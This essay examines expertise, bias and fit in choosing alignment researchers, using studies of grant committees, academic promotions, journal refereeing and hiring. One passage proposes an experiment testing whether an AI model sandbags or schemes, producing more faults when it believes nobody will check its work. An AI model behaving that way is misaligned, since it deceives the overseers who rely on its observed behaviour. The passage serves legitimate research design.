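The epidemiologist's intellectual distance from the evaluator may help her at first, because the evaluator doesn't know how models of infection usually go wrong and will miss problems that another epidemiologist would spot. But the combination of methods and topic could easily make the proposal one of the most novel, and Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals received the lowest scores. The epidemiologist may also have no referee in alignment, and perhaps no alignment researcher has read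 her best papers. A small pilot experiment would probably help her more than a better-written proposal, because it would give a sceptical evaluator new evidence.

If the evaluator rejects her only because nobody has tried the method, that is caution about novelty and not viewpoint bias.

The insider uses a familiar method, and the evaluator knows many ways it could fail. If he shares her belief that probes can reveal what a model is thinking, she may excuse some of these weaknesses as problems that every good project has. If he instead proposes the same experiments because he expects them to show that probes don't work, he faces the same specialist's scrutiny without her sympathy. He could then score lower than the epidemiologist, whose opinion of probes the evaluator didn't ask about.

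## Whether close experts or neutral outsiders judge better

An organisation that wanted a fair verdict on the sceptic's probe experiments could send them to someone with no stake in probes. That person would have less reason to be biased but might not notice that an experiment couldn't work. The specialists who know enough to notice tend to have strong opinions about probes, so a rule against reviewers with strong opinions would exclude most of them.

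In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) used NIH grant committees to measure whether reviewers' expertise or their bias matters more. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, which in economics means they are at least as large.

### How to tell bias from knowledge

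The study's working paper, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method in detail, though its estimates differ somewhat from the published ones. It covers 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant from 1992 to 2005. About 30 scientists attended a typical committee meeting. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Applicants can't easily create such ties, whereas they could easily cite reviewers themselves. The ties are also mostly intellectual, since NIH rules barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it.

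Scientists whom many reviewers cite are probably better than average, so it proves little that committees fund them more often. Li got round this problem by comparing permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and typically assess eight to ten applications per meeting in detail. Temporary members assess one or two and often miss the votes on the rest. The two groups have similar publication records, and many scientists serve in both roles at different times. Li could therefore compare two applicants at the same meeting who each had one close reviewer, permanent in one case and temporary in the other. The applicants should be about equally good, but the permanent reviewer has more influence.

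Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. These grants require such strong preliminary results that applicants often publish the work even if the NIH turns them down. She looked for articles that each applicant published within a year of the review and that shared words with the application's title. She measured quality by how many citations those articles had received by 2008. The grant could hardly have affected articles that came out so soon. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, which exist because NIH institutes have different budgets. The funded ones did no better on her measure.

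Bias should raise the chances of everyone close to the reviewer, whether their work is good or bad, whereas knowledge of the subject should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart. Li therefore estimated how much closeness helped applicants in general, and how much more closely funding followed later citations when a permanent member knew the applicant's work.

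### What closeness did to NIH decisions

Before adjustment, each extra permanent reviewer who had cited an applicant was associated with a 15.3% higher chance of funding. Adjusting for applicants' past records cut this to 7.1%. The figure fell further, to 3.1% (0.7 percentage points), when Li compared only applicants with the same total number of close reviewers. So most of the apparent advantage of having close reviewers came from being a better scientist.

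Li attributes about 0.5 percentage points to bias, about as much as an application would gain from being a quarter of a standard deviation better. The committees were also better at judging applicants whose work a permanent member knew. Among applicants with only one close reviewer, 100 more later citations went with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding if that reviewer was permanent, compared with 0.67 points if the reviewer was temporary.

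Reviewers who seem biased toward work in their own areas might know of merits that citations miss. Li replies that reviewers' decisions followed citations more closely in their own areas, when backing underrated work there should have made them follow citations less closely. This is a good reply, though a reviewer could be better at predicting citations and also know about other merits.

Li then estimated what the committees would have funded if they had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 applications would have had different outcomes, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published study, puts the loss at around 3%.

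That is a small gain, and the committees differed by much more. An application one standard deviation better had a 6.3% higher chance of funding at the median committee and a 13.3% higher chance at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded, perhaps because those committees had other aims, such as supporting new investigators.

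The comparison also includes no real outsiders. Every NIH committee specialises in a theme, so even a reviewer who had never cited an applicant worked in the same broad area. We can't infer from Li's result how well a physicist would have judged the same applications.

Li's reviewers favoured work close to their own, while the specialists that Boudreau and colleagues studied were harsher on it. Those specialists worked on similar topics, which rivals can also do. Li's ties were based on citations, and a scientist who cites someone has usually found the work useful, so her ties are more likely to connect people from the same school of thought.

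### How much bias an expert can have

A simple model shows when a biased expert is still the better judge. An evaluator has one place and two applicants, one from her own school of thought and one from another. Each applicant's quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She estimates each applicant's quality with a random error of standard deviation s, adds b to her estimate for the applicant from her own school, and picks the applicant with the higher total.

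Before she adds b, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of

d = √(2 + 2s²)

A gap of size D in favour of her own school's applicant means that his expected quality is D/d² and the other applicant's is −D/d². She picks her own school's applicant whenever D is above −b. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the expected quality of the person she chooses:

(2/d) × φ(b/d)

where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve.

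Suppose the expert has an error of 0.5 and a neutral outsider an error of 1.5. With no bias, the expert's choice has an expected quality of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the outsider's and 0 for a random pick. The table shows what happens as the expert becomes more biased.

| Expert's bias (b) | Expected quality of her choice | Chance that the other school's applicant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
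| 0.5 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 26% |
| 1.55 | 0.31 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 10% |

The expert remains the better judge until her bias reaches about 1.55 standard deviations of quality. Small biases hardly lower the average quality of her choices, because they mostly change decisions between applicants who looked about equally good. But even with a bias as small as 0.5, the other school's applicant loses nearly a quarter of his chances.

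At 1.55, the expert and the outsider choose people of the same average quality but treat dissenters differently. When the applicant from outside the expert's school is the better of the two, the outsider picks him 69% of the time and the expert about a third of the time. When the applicant from her own school is better, the expert almost always picks him. An organisation that checked only the average quality of the people it admitted couldn't tell the two evaluators apart. A rejected dissenter could apply elsewhere, but this helps him less if the other evaluators share the expert's bias.

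In this model, Li's estimate for one extra permanent reviewer corresponds roughly to a bias of 0.25. With that bias, the expert would judge far better than the outsider, and the other school's applicant would still win 44% of the time. But Li's estimate is of one reviewer's effect on a whole committee's decision. The bias of someone who decides alone could be much larger, and Li couldn't measure it because the NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores after each meeting.

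In Li's model, a committee knows that its adviser may be biased. It follows her advice when her bias is small, because it values her knowledge, and ignores her advice when her bias is too large. A mentor who picks her own fellows has no committee to decide when her bias is too large to trust her judgment.

### Advisers and acquaintances on Spanish committees

Unlike the NIH, Spain in effect allowed co-authors and colleagues to judge each other. From 2002 to 2006, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a Spanish public university first had to qualify before a national committee of seven. Officials chose the members by lottery from all eligible professors. Members were supposed to withdraw if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but only 22 of the 832 professors assigned to judge their own doctoral students resigned.

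*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) used this lottery to study more than 30,000 applications. Better candidates may have more connections, but the lottery decided which of those connections ended up on the committee. A candidate's chance of promotion rose by 78% if the lottery picked their doctoral adviser or a co-author. It rose by 35% for a colleague from the same university and by 19% for a weak tie, such as a professor who had once sat on a thesis committee with the candidate. With about ten candidates for each position, a 78% increase would raise an average candidate's chance from roughly 10% to 18%.

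Zinovyeva and Bagues then followed the candidates' research for five years. Those who won promotion with a weak tie on the committee were later more productive than other successful candidates. Those with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had worse research records before and after the decision. In the published version (2015), they conclude that for close ties, bias outweighs any gain in information, while weaker ties may improve selection.

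This fits the model if an acquaintance knows a good deal about a candidate but isn't very attached to him. His adviser knows even more, so her error is smaller, but her bias outweighs that advantage.

Advisers may also have rewarded qualities that publications don't show, such as a willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this explains such a large advantage, because eligible evaluators said in a survey that publications mattered most. The bias could be favouritism, a preference for the evaluator's own school of thought, or both. An alignment mentor assessing her former fellow could be biased in the same ways.

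### Editors and referees at an economics journal

In *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023) studied nearly 8,000 papers submitted between 2007 and 2018 to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading journal in applied economics. Its editors reject just over two-thirds of submissions without sending them to referees. Authors were 5.2 percentage points more likely to get past this first decision if they had attended the same doctoral programme as the editor, and 12.2 points more likely if they and the editor belonged to the same programme at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists. The bureau's programmes bring together people who work on related subjects, so shared membership is probably a better sign of a shared school of thought than a shared university is.

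Only one editor made the first decision on each paper, so Carrell and colleagues had to adjust for authors' past records. Some of the advantage could still come from connected authors writing better papers. The evidence on referees is stronger because several referees often reported on the same paper. A referee was 6.2 percentage points more likely to give a positive report if an author came from her own doctoral programme, and 3.7 points more likely if an author was a past or present colleague. Both estimates are only marginally significant.

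Carrell and colleagues also found that accepted papers by the editor's co-authors, or by co-authors of those co-authors, later received significantly fewer citations than other papers the same editor had accepted. This suggests that the editor held them to a lower standard. Papers by authors with ties to the referees received slightly more citations, though the evidence for this is weaker. The two kinds of tie may have had different results because an editor can discount a referee's enthusiasm for a friend's paper, while nobody discounts the editor's own enthusiasm. In the published version, Carrell and colleagues (2024) report only "some evidence" that better-connected papers receive fewer citations.

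| Study | Tie | Effect on the decision | Later record of the work or people chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Permanent reviewer had cited the applicant | 3.1% better chance of funding | Slightly better overall than if committees had ignored ties |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Acquaintance | 19% better chance of promotion | Better |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Adviser or co-author | 78% better chance of promotion | Worse |
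| Carrell and colleagues | Author close to the editor | 5 to 27 points more likely to avoid early rejection | Fewer citations |
| Carrell and colleagues | Author close to a referee | About 4 to 6 points more likely to get a positive report | Slightly more citations, on weak evidence |

Overall, selection seems to improve when evaluators know a candidate's work and to get worse when they are close to the candidate and have a lot of power over the decision. A mentor who has read an applicant's research but never worked with him is probably the best judge of his execution. None of the three studies recorded what anyone believed, so they provide less evidence about how well the mentor would judge his choice of problem.

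### Citations as the measure of quality in alignment

Li's conclusion depends on later citations being a fair measure of quality. She warns that established scientists may get credit simply for being established. Citations would then seem to justify favouring them, even though citations themselves reflect "bias in the scientific community at large". Her comparison largely removes the effect of fame, because applicants cited by the same number of reviewers should be about equally well known. But it can't remove the effect of a mistaken belief that nearly everyone in a field shares, because the reviewers and the people who later cite the work would make the same mistake.

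This is a serious problem in alignment because the field is small and the people who assess newcomers often cite them later. If most assessors believe in interpretability, they will choose more interpretability researchers and then cite their papers, whether or not interpretability makes AI safer. Biomedical researchers have fashions too, but they eventually find out whether a treatment works on patients.

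Judging by citations could make a biased expert appear to have better taste than an unbiased one. Suppose in the model that citations add 0.5 to the measured quality of anyone from the evaluator's school, however good their work is. Measured by citations, the choices of an expert with a bias of 1 would then score 0.78 and those of an unbiased expert 0.75, although their true quality is 0.41 and 0.50 respectively.

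Experts may also have a smaller knowledge advantage in alignment than in Li's NIH study. NIH applicants describe research that is often nearly complete, and Li measured its quality by papers that appeared within a year, so her experts were good at recognising sound work that already existed. An alignment evaluator may have to forecast from 300 words whether a line of research will matter in ten years. If an expert's error on such forecasts is 1.3 and an outsider's is 1.5, the expert stops being the better judge when her bias reaches about 1, rather than 1.55.

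Experts should therefore have the largest advantage on technical questions, such as whether a probe's training data contain the answer the probe is supposed to detect, and the smallest on whether probes are worth building.

Neutral outsiders may also be hard to find. A machine-learning professor who has never worked on alignment may think the dangers are exaggerated, and an evaluator from a rival school would be biased in the other direction. A panel with an expert from each school might keep the experts' knowledge and cancel some of their bias.

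Li has suggested that bias may also discourage researchers, an effect her comparison of funded research couldn't measure. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she asks whether a scientist who expects reviewers to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her research or her application. She told the American Economic Association that students may be put off entering a field at all if it seems like an "old boys club". Likewise, a good researcher who doubts that interpretability will work may not apply to mentors who believe in it, and no study of their decisions would include her.

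## Cultural similarity and judgments of fit in hiring

Most employers consider whether an applicant will fit in as well as whether they can do the job. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied how elite banks, law firms and consultancies choose new recruits, and found that interviewers often cared more about hiring people like themselves than about who would be most productive. Alignment organisations also hire for fit, though they usually mean fit with a mission.

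### What interviewers meant by fit

Lauren Rivera, a sociologist, interviewed 120 people involved in hiring between 2006 and 2008, 40 from each industry. She asked what they looked for and how they had judged recent candidates. She also asked those who screened résumés to talk through invented ones. For nine months, she worked as an unpaid recruiting intern at a firm she calls Holt Halliday. Holt didn't let her sit in on interviews, but she talked to the interviewers afterwards and watched the hiring committee choose. She had planned to study gender, but turned to similarity because interviewers brought it up so often.

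The evaluators in Rivera's study mostly used "fit" to mean that a candidate resembled the firm's employees in leisure interests, background and manner. They rated skill with clients separately, as "polish". About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", in which they considered whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. When Rivera asked them to rank their criteria for job interviews, 72 of the 120 put fit first (30 of the 40 in law, 26 in banking and 16 in consulting).

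New consultants do the most teamwork and new lawyers the least, so the demands of the job don't explain this order. Rivera attributes it to the interviews, because law firms relied on informal conversation, while consultancies also gave candidates a business problem and could judge how they solved it. Three industries are too few to confirm her explanation, but it suggests that a mentor who has watched a fellow work for two weeks would rely less on fit than one who has talked to an applicant for 20 minutes.

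### How similarity helped candidates

Rivera describes three processes. First, firms asked interviewers to assess fit, so even those who disliked the idea did so. One consultant told her that fit shouldn't be considered at all, but that she used it because firms wanted it. What counted as fit depended on the firm. An invented applicant, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and rowing on his résumé. A hiring manager at a "scrappy" law firm rejected him because of these sports, although he had good enough grades and relevant work experience. A manager at a more genteel investment bank picked him because she thought he would get along with people on the trading floor.

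In the second process, interviewers understood and valued experience like their own. A banker who had gone to Yale knew that one of its degrees was among the toughest, while other interviewers might have dismissed it as an easy option. This is real knowledge, like that of the NIH reviewers who were better at judging work in their own area. But some interviewers assumed that whatever had worked for them was a good sign. One interviewer, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes among the invented applicants above people with higher grades, more prestigious universities and relevant experience.

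A consultant called Howard came closest to showing viewpoint bias. His firm told interviewers to assess how interested candidates were in working there, and he gave one candidate a good score because she offered "answers that I would give" and had chosen the firm through reasoning like his own. A candidate with different but equally good reasons might have scored lower.

The third process is enthusiasm. A candidate needed an interviewer who was excited enough to argue for him in the committee, and shared interests were among the strongest sources of that excitement. This could help unusual people too. One soft-spoken banker, who felt unlike his colleagues, had argued for a candidate only once, successfully, for a shy man whom others might have passed over for someone more confident. By the same logic, an applicant who doubts a popular alignment agenda needs an interviewer who shares his doubts,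 though one may be enough.

Enthusiasm also affected what the committee heard. Another banker admitted that when he was getting on very well with a candidate, he skipped the numerical questions because he didn't want to see the person flounder. He could then report that the interview had gone well, and his notes would have shown no weakness with numbers because he hadn't tested for it.

Of the 120 people, 117 described judging candidates in the first of these ways, and at least 94 described each of the others.

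### How far the evidence carries over

Beliefs differ from the hobbies, experience and self-presentation that Rivera studied, because an evaluator can reasonably treat a candidate's view of AI risk as some evidence of his judgment about alignment, whereas nobody thinks that playing squash is evidence of good judgment about banking. An evaluator's preference for people who share her beliefs is therefore easier to justify than a preference for squash players, and harder for her to recognise as a preference.

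Most of the candidates had also passed a skills threshold, with decent grades from prestigious universities, and interviewers described the work as "not rocket science". Alignment research requires more specialised skill, so fit should matter less. But a shared outlook could still determine which strong applicants a very selective programme accepts.

Rivera didn't measure how well the recruits later performed, so her study can't show whether the firms lost anything by hiring this way. She also relied heavily on interviewers' own accounts of their decisions. The invented résumés she used to prompt discussion differed in several respects at once, so the exercise wasn't a controlled experiment.

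### Whether people who fit do better work

Employers have sensible reasons to want some kinds of similarity. People with the same goals may trust one another more easily and spend less time arguing about what to do. They may also stay longer, which mattered to the firms Rivera studied because most new recruits left within four years. Rivera accepts that similarity can help with trust and communication, but notes that it can also make teams less attentive to their tasks and worse at making decisions.

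*The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of earlier studies of fit between employees and organisations, some of which measured shared values specifically. The table gives the estimated correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| Outcome | All kinds of fit | Shared values only |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.15 | 0.14 |
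| Staying in the job | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Attitudes, such as job satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.48 |

If fit and performance both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, the better-fitting of two employees is also the better performer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.15 this is about 55%, slightly better than chance. Arthur and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.39 for problem-solving scores from assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks, which would give 63%. Fit also correlated less with performance on the job's own tasks (0.10) than with supporting colleagues and the organisation (0.22).

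Sharing an employer's values seems to have more to do with staying than with performing well, although the figure of 0.38 rests on only five correlations covering 942 people. All the performance studies used people who already had the job. The worst-fitting applicants may never have been hired, or may have left, so these studies could understate the link between fit and performance. Arthur and colleagues think employers shouldn't select for fit without checking that it predicts performance in the jobs they are filling.

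According to one theory, organisations become uniform because people apply to those that match their values, the organisations choose the applicants most like themselves, and recruits who don't match tend to leave. A small preference at each stage could eventually produce a team that agrees about nearly everything.

### Fit with a mission and fit with an interviewer

Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005), in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, reviewed 172 studies and distinguished a person's fit with a job, an organisation, a group and a supervisor. A candidate may suit an organisation very well but have little in common with the interviewer.

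Rivera makes a similar distinction in Kellogg Insight's *Stop Hiring for "Cultural Fit"* (2020). She thinks hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when an employer looks for people suited to its mission and strategy, but that most interviewers go by how they feel around the candidate. Her example of a useful culture is Southwest Airlines, whose emphasis on fun helps its crews turn planes around faster. To test for fit with that culture, an interviewer could ask how a candidate would handle a disgruntled customer, which is more informative than asking what the candidate does for fun.

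Interviewers can easily mistake one kind of fit for the other. A lawyer in Rivera's original study said he measured candidates' fit against himself "because that's all you have to go on". An interviewer at an alignment organisation may likewise judge candidates' fit with its mission by her own reasons for joining. If she joined because she expects AI systems to become skilled deceivers, she may think a candidate who wants to prevent accidents in hospitals and power grids has misunderstood the mission, even if it covers both concerns.

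### From caring about safety to sharing a forecast

An interview question about values becomes a question about forecasts when a candidate who cares as much as the interviewer could answer no because he disagrees about the facts. Suppose a candidate's enthusiasm for safety work is proportional to how much he cares about preventing a catastrophe times how likely he thinks one is. If he cares twice as much as another applicant but thinks a catastrophe is a tenth as likely, he will seem only a fifth as enthusiastic. An interviewer who notices only his enthusiasm may conclude that he doesn't care.

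The criteria on alignment organisations' hiring pages vary widely in how much agreement they require. In one advertisement for alignment research, Anthropic asks candidates to "care about the impacts of AI". Almost any thoughtful person could say yes to that, including someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated. Redwood Research wants candidates with a deep interest in AI safety and in mitigating potential risks. For its fellowship, Anthropic looks for people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This criterion is still mainly about motives, but it presupposes that the risks are large enough to work on.

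In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team go further, listing mission alignment first among the qualities they especially want. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They write that people on the team are "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" and that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they feel a responsibility to do something about it. The sense of responsibility is a value, but the rest is a cautious forecast. Someone who put the chance of AGI within ten years at 15% could honestly agree that it might come soon, while someone who put it at 1% probably couldn't, however much they wanted to prevent a disaster. The team also says its members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan.

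The post describes the team's approach in order to attract candidates who are enthusiastic about it, which is a reasonable way to find people who will enjoy the work. The team concentrates on systems much more capable than today's because it expects that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to the dangerous ones. But Farquhar and Shah concede that this focus has probably made the team late to some useful research on current systems. If the team mostly hires people who share that focus, it will have fewer members likely to notice the next such opportunity.

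Google's formal advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), lists only technical skills and experience as qualifications. Applicants who haven't seen the team's own post might not realise that their expectations about AGI matter.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, asks job candidates to agree with a policy. In its advertisement for *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, MIRI seeks someone who wants to work towards its goals, which it sums up as "the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI". To agree, a candidate has to believe both that AI may become dangerous enough to need shutting down and that an off switch is a sensible remedy. A researcher who shares MIRI's fears but expects governments to misuse the switch could fail to meet the second requirement.

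| Employer | What it asks for | What a candidate has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | Care about AI's impacts | A value |
| Anthropic, fellowship | Motivation to reduce catastrophic risks | A value, and that the risks are serious |
| Google DeepMind, alignment team | Belief that AGI might come soon and could be disastrous | A value and a forecast |
| MIRI, governance team | Support for an off switch | A value, a forecast and a policy |

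How much agreement an employer can fairly require depends on the job. *MIRI Comms is hiring* describes a team that will put "the MIRI worldview" in front of as many people as possible, and a writer who rejected that worldview would do this badly. The case for requiring agreement is weaker for a researcher studying whether an off switch would work, since someone who already wants one may be too easily convinced. Employers also change strategy. When MIRI moved its focus from technical alignment research to communication and governance in 2023, a recruit chosen for agreeing with its old plans might not have agreed with the new ones, while one chosen for caring about the danger would have been more likely to remain useful.

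An employer's mission can also exclude people with the opposite worry. According to its *Interview guide*, OpenAI seeks people with diverse perspectives who are passionate about building safe AGI. A careful researcher who thinks nobody should build AGI yet would struggle to show that passion, although MIRI might welcome her. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle very advanced AI, is unusually open to dissent. It invites researchers to pursue their own agendas and to identify where its work is "off-base", provided they focus on the transition to a society with superintelligent AI. Even that focus assumes the transition is likely enough to prepare for.

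Interview questions can also mix values and forecasts. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, and the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the questions are suggested but not fully scripted. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. On an anonymous workplace site, another candidate recalled saying they wouldn't be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Nobody outside the company knows whether the answer affected the hiring decision.

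The question seems designed to find out whether candidates care more about safety than money, which the company can legitimately ask. But a candidate might also be unhappy because he expects less careful companies to carry on, in which case Anthropic's sacrifice would make nobody safer. To find out, the interviewer could ask him to suppose that stopping would prevent a disaster. If he would then accept the loss, he shares the company's priorities and disagrees with her only about what its competitors would do.

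## Community vocabulary as a sign of good judgment

Evaluators also judge candidates by how they talk. Alignment researchers have many terms of their own, such as "takeoff speed" (how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), "sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse than one can), and "scheming" (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Candidates who use these terms correctly sound as if they understand the field, and they often do.

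*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Five of the seven described screening questions that tested candidates' familiarity with the community, including which events they had attended and how fluently they used its vocabulary. One person had to screen candidates for "taste" without any shared definition of it. Most of the professionals came from fields such as policy, law and operations, so mentors choosing researchers may screen differently.

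### What fluency tells an evaluator

Someone who can explain how sandbagging differs from incompetence has probably read some of the research. They will also need less explanation, which matters to a mentor who meets each fellow once a week. Their fluency also suggests that they care about the subject, since few people would read about takeoff speeds otherwise.

Some hiring managers expect a candidate to have thought about AI improving very quickly, but don't mind if he has never heard the phrase "takeoff speed". This is fairer to newcomers than testing vocabulary, though a manager who also expects the candidate to find such rapid improvement plausible is still testing for agreement.

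Evaluators have better evidence about people they know. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, the dominant hiring signal is having worked with someone or hearing a trusted colleague praise them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, says that vetting strangers takes much more effort. Vocabulary therefore probably matters most for applicants unknown to evaluators and their colleagues, who have had the fewest chances to learn it.

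### When a sign carries information

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why employers can learn something from a qualification even if it teaches nothing useful. It has to cost weak candidates more than good ones. If a place is worth V to a candidate, a sign separates the two groups when

cost to good candidates < V < cost to weak candidates

A sign distinguishes good candidates from weak ones when only the good ones find it worth acquiring. If both groups do, everyone acquires it and the employer learns nothing from it.

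Alignment vocabulary seems easy to learn, even without good judgment. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field for most generalist roles in weeks, but that the judgment and experience needed for senior roles take years to develop. A weak candidate can also spend a few weeks reading and learn the words, even if he struggles to follow the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments.

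The cost depends heavily on whom a candidate knows. Suppose that half of all applicants have good judgment, and that half have friends in the field. Among those with friends in it, 90% of the good candidates and 85% of the weak ones are fluent, because they hear the terms at dinner. Among the others, 30% of the good candidates and 10% of the weak ones are fluent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that each applicant is good:

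| Applicant | If fluent | If not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Has friends in the field | 51% | 40% |
| Has no friends in the field | 75% | 44% |
| Evaluator doesn't know which | 56% | 43% |

Fluency in the community's vocabulary is good evidence of an outsider's judgment, because outsiders have to work to acquire it, but it says almost nothing about an insider's. An evaluator who ignores this difference will slightly overrate fluent insiders and badly underrate fluent outsiders. If she shortlists only fluent applicants, she keeps 85% of the weak insiders and loses 70% of the good outsiders.

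Signs that take more effort can have a similar problem. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* accepts that volunteering, public writing and networking may be reasonable signs of commitment, but points out that they are harder for people with established careers and financial obligations. A parent who can't afford six months of unpaid work may be just as committed as a student who can.

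AI tools have made it easier for everyone to write fluently. Arvan, in *Hiring When Every Resume Looks the Same*, describes 73 applications for two research assistant posts, most of which claimed the same skills. A language model can also fill a plain proposal with alignment terms in seconds. Conversation is harder to fake, at least for now. One recruiter interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

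### One idea in two vocabularies

Suppose a researcher wants to give an AI model 1,000 coding tasks, attach to half of them a notice that someone will check the work, and count the faults in each half. An alignment researcher might describe the project like this:

> We will test for scheming by measuring whether good behaviour under oversight generalises to unmonitored deployment. If the model sandbags when it expects no oversight, behavioural evaluations will overstate how aligned it is.

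An economist who studies tax audits might write:

> We will treat the model as an agent whose principal inspects only part of its work. If faults are more common where the agent expects no inspection, the principal should inspect at random and without notice.

("Principal" is the economist's word for whoever the agent works for.)

An evaluator learns from the first version that the applicant knows what alignment researchers worry about and has probably read about similar experiments. She may also feel that he shares her concerns. But calling the behavior "scheming" assumes an explanation. A model with hidden goals might write worse code when it expects nobody to check, but so might a model that has only learned from human examples that people take more care over work someone will inspect.

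The second version offers a practical remedy and draws on extensive research on inspections. Readers can't tell from it whether the economist knows that models can sometimes recognise a test. It also assumes that a model responds to the risk of getting caught much as a taxpayer does.

Both versions omit the fact that adding the notice changes the prompt. Almost any added sentence can affect a model's output, so the experiment needs a third batch of tasks with an irrelevant notice of the same length. A senior researcher would learn more about both applicants' judgment by asking how they would interpret a rise in faults without that third batch than from the vocabulary either one uses.

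An evaluator who knows only one community's vocabulary may also misjudge originality. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who tend to "reinvent" existing methods. A proposal that reinvents a method could look original to an alignment mentor who had never seen that method under its older name.

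Experiments suggest that technical language can help or hurt a writer. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant statements about the brain. Members of the public and neuroscience students found explanations more satisfying with these statements, especially when the explanations were bad, but neuroscience experts did not. This suggests that senior alignment researchers should be able to spot empty uses of their own terms, but recruiters without a research background may be less able to.

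In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words made writers seem less intelligent, apparently because their texts were harder to read. An alignment researcher reads alignment terms easily, but an economist's terms, such as "principal" and "agent", may slow her down. If unfamiliar terms have the same effect as long words, she could think the economist less able for that reason alone. Nobody seems to have tested this with alignment proposals, though it would be easy to do by randomly assigning evaluators to read the same proposal in one vocabulary or the other.

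### Safety and ethics authors in separate networks

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used vocabulary to map the AI safety and AI ethics communities. They associate safety with deceptive systems and existential risk, and ethics with present harms such as social bias. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for any of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed irrelevant papers from the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

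Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper that scored 1 was purely safety, one that scored 0 was purely ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. Then they linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community. To check whether this could be chance, Roytburg and Miller compared it with two null models, versions of the network in which community makes no difference. The first kept the links and randomly shuffled the authors' community labels 1,000 times. With two communities of similar size, this should put about half of the links within a community. The second rewired the links but kept the number of links each author had. The real figure was significantly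 higher than in either model.

The labeling method accounts for some of this result. Authors get their labels from the same papers that link them to their co-authors, so two people who write about reward hacking together both move towards the safety side. Shuffling the labels removes this connection, so the real network would show more homophily than the shuffled ones even if authors ignored community when they chose collaborators.

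The 83.1% also depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The two researchers say the figure covers authors who work exclusively on safety or on ethics. But by their definitions, a purely safety author can't have written with a purely ethics author, because any matching term in the joint paper would make one of them mixed. The links between communities must therefore involve mixed authors.

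The published figures suggest that Roytburg and Miller put each mixed author on one side. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within the community. If there are only two groups, then for each link between them there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics, and the overall share is

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

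This matches the published figure. Dividing the mixed authors differently could change it a good deal.

Another of their measures shows a milder separation. In the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors.

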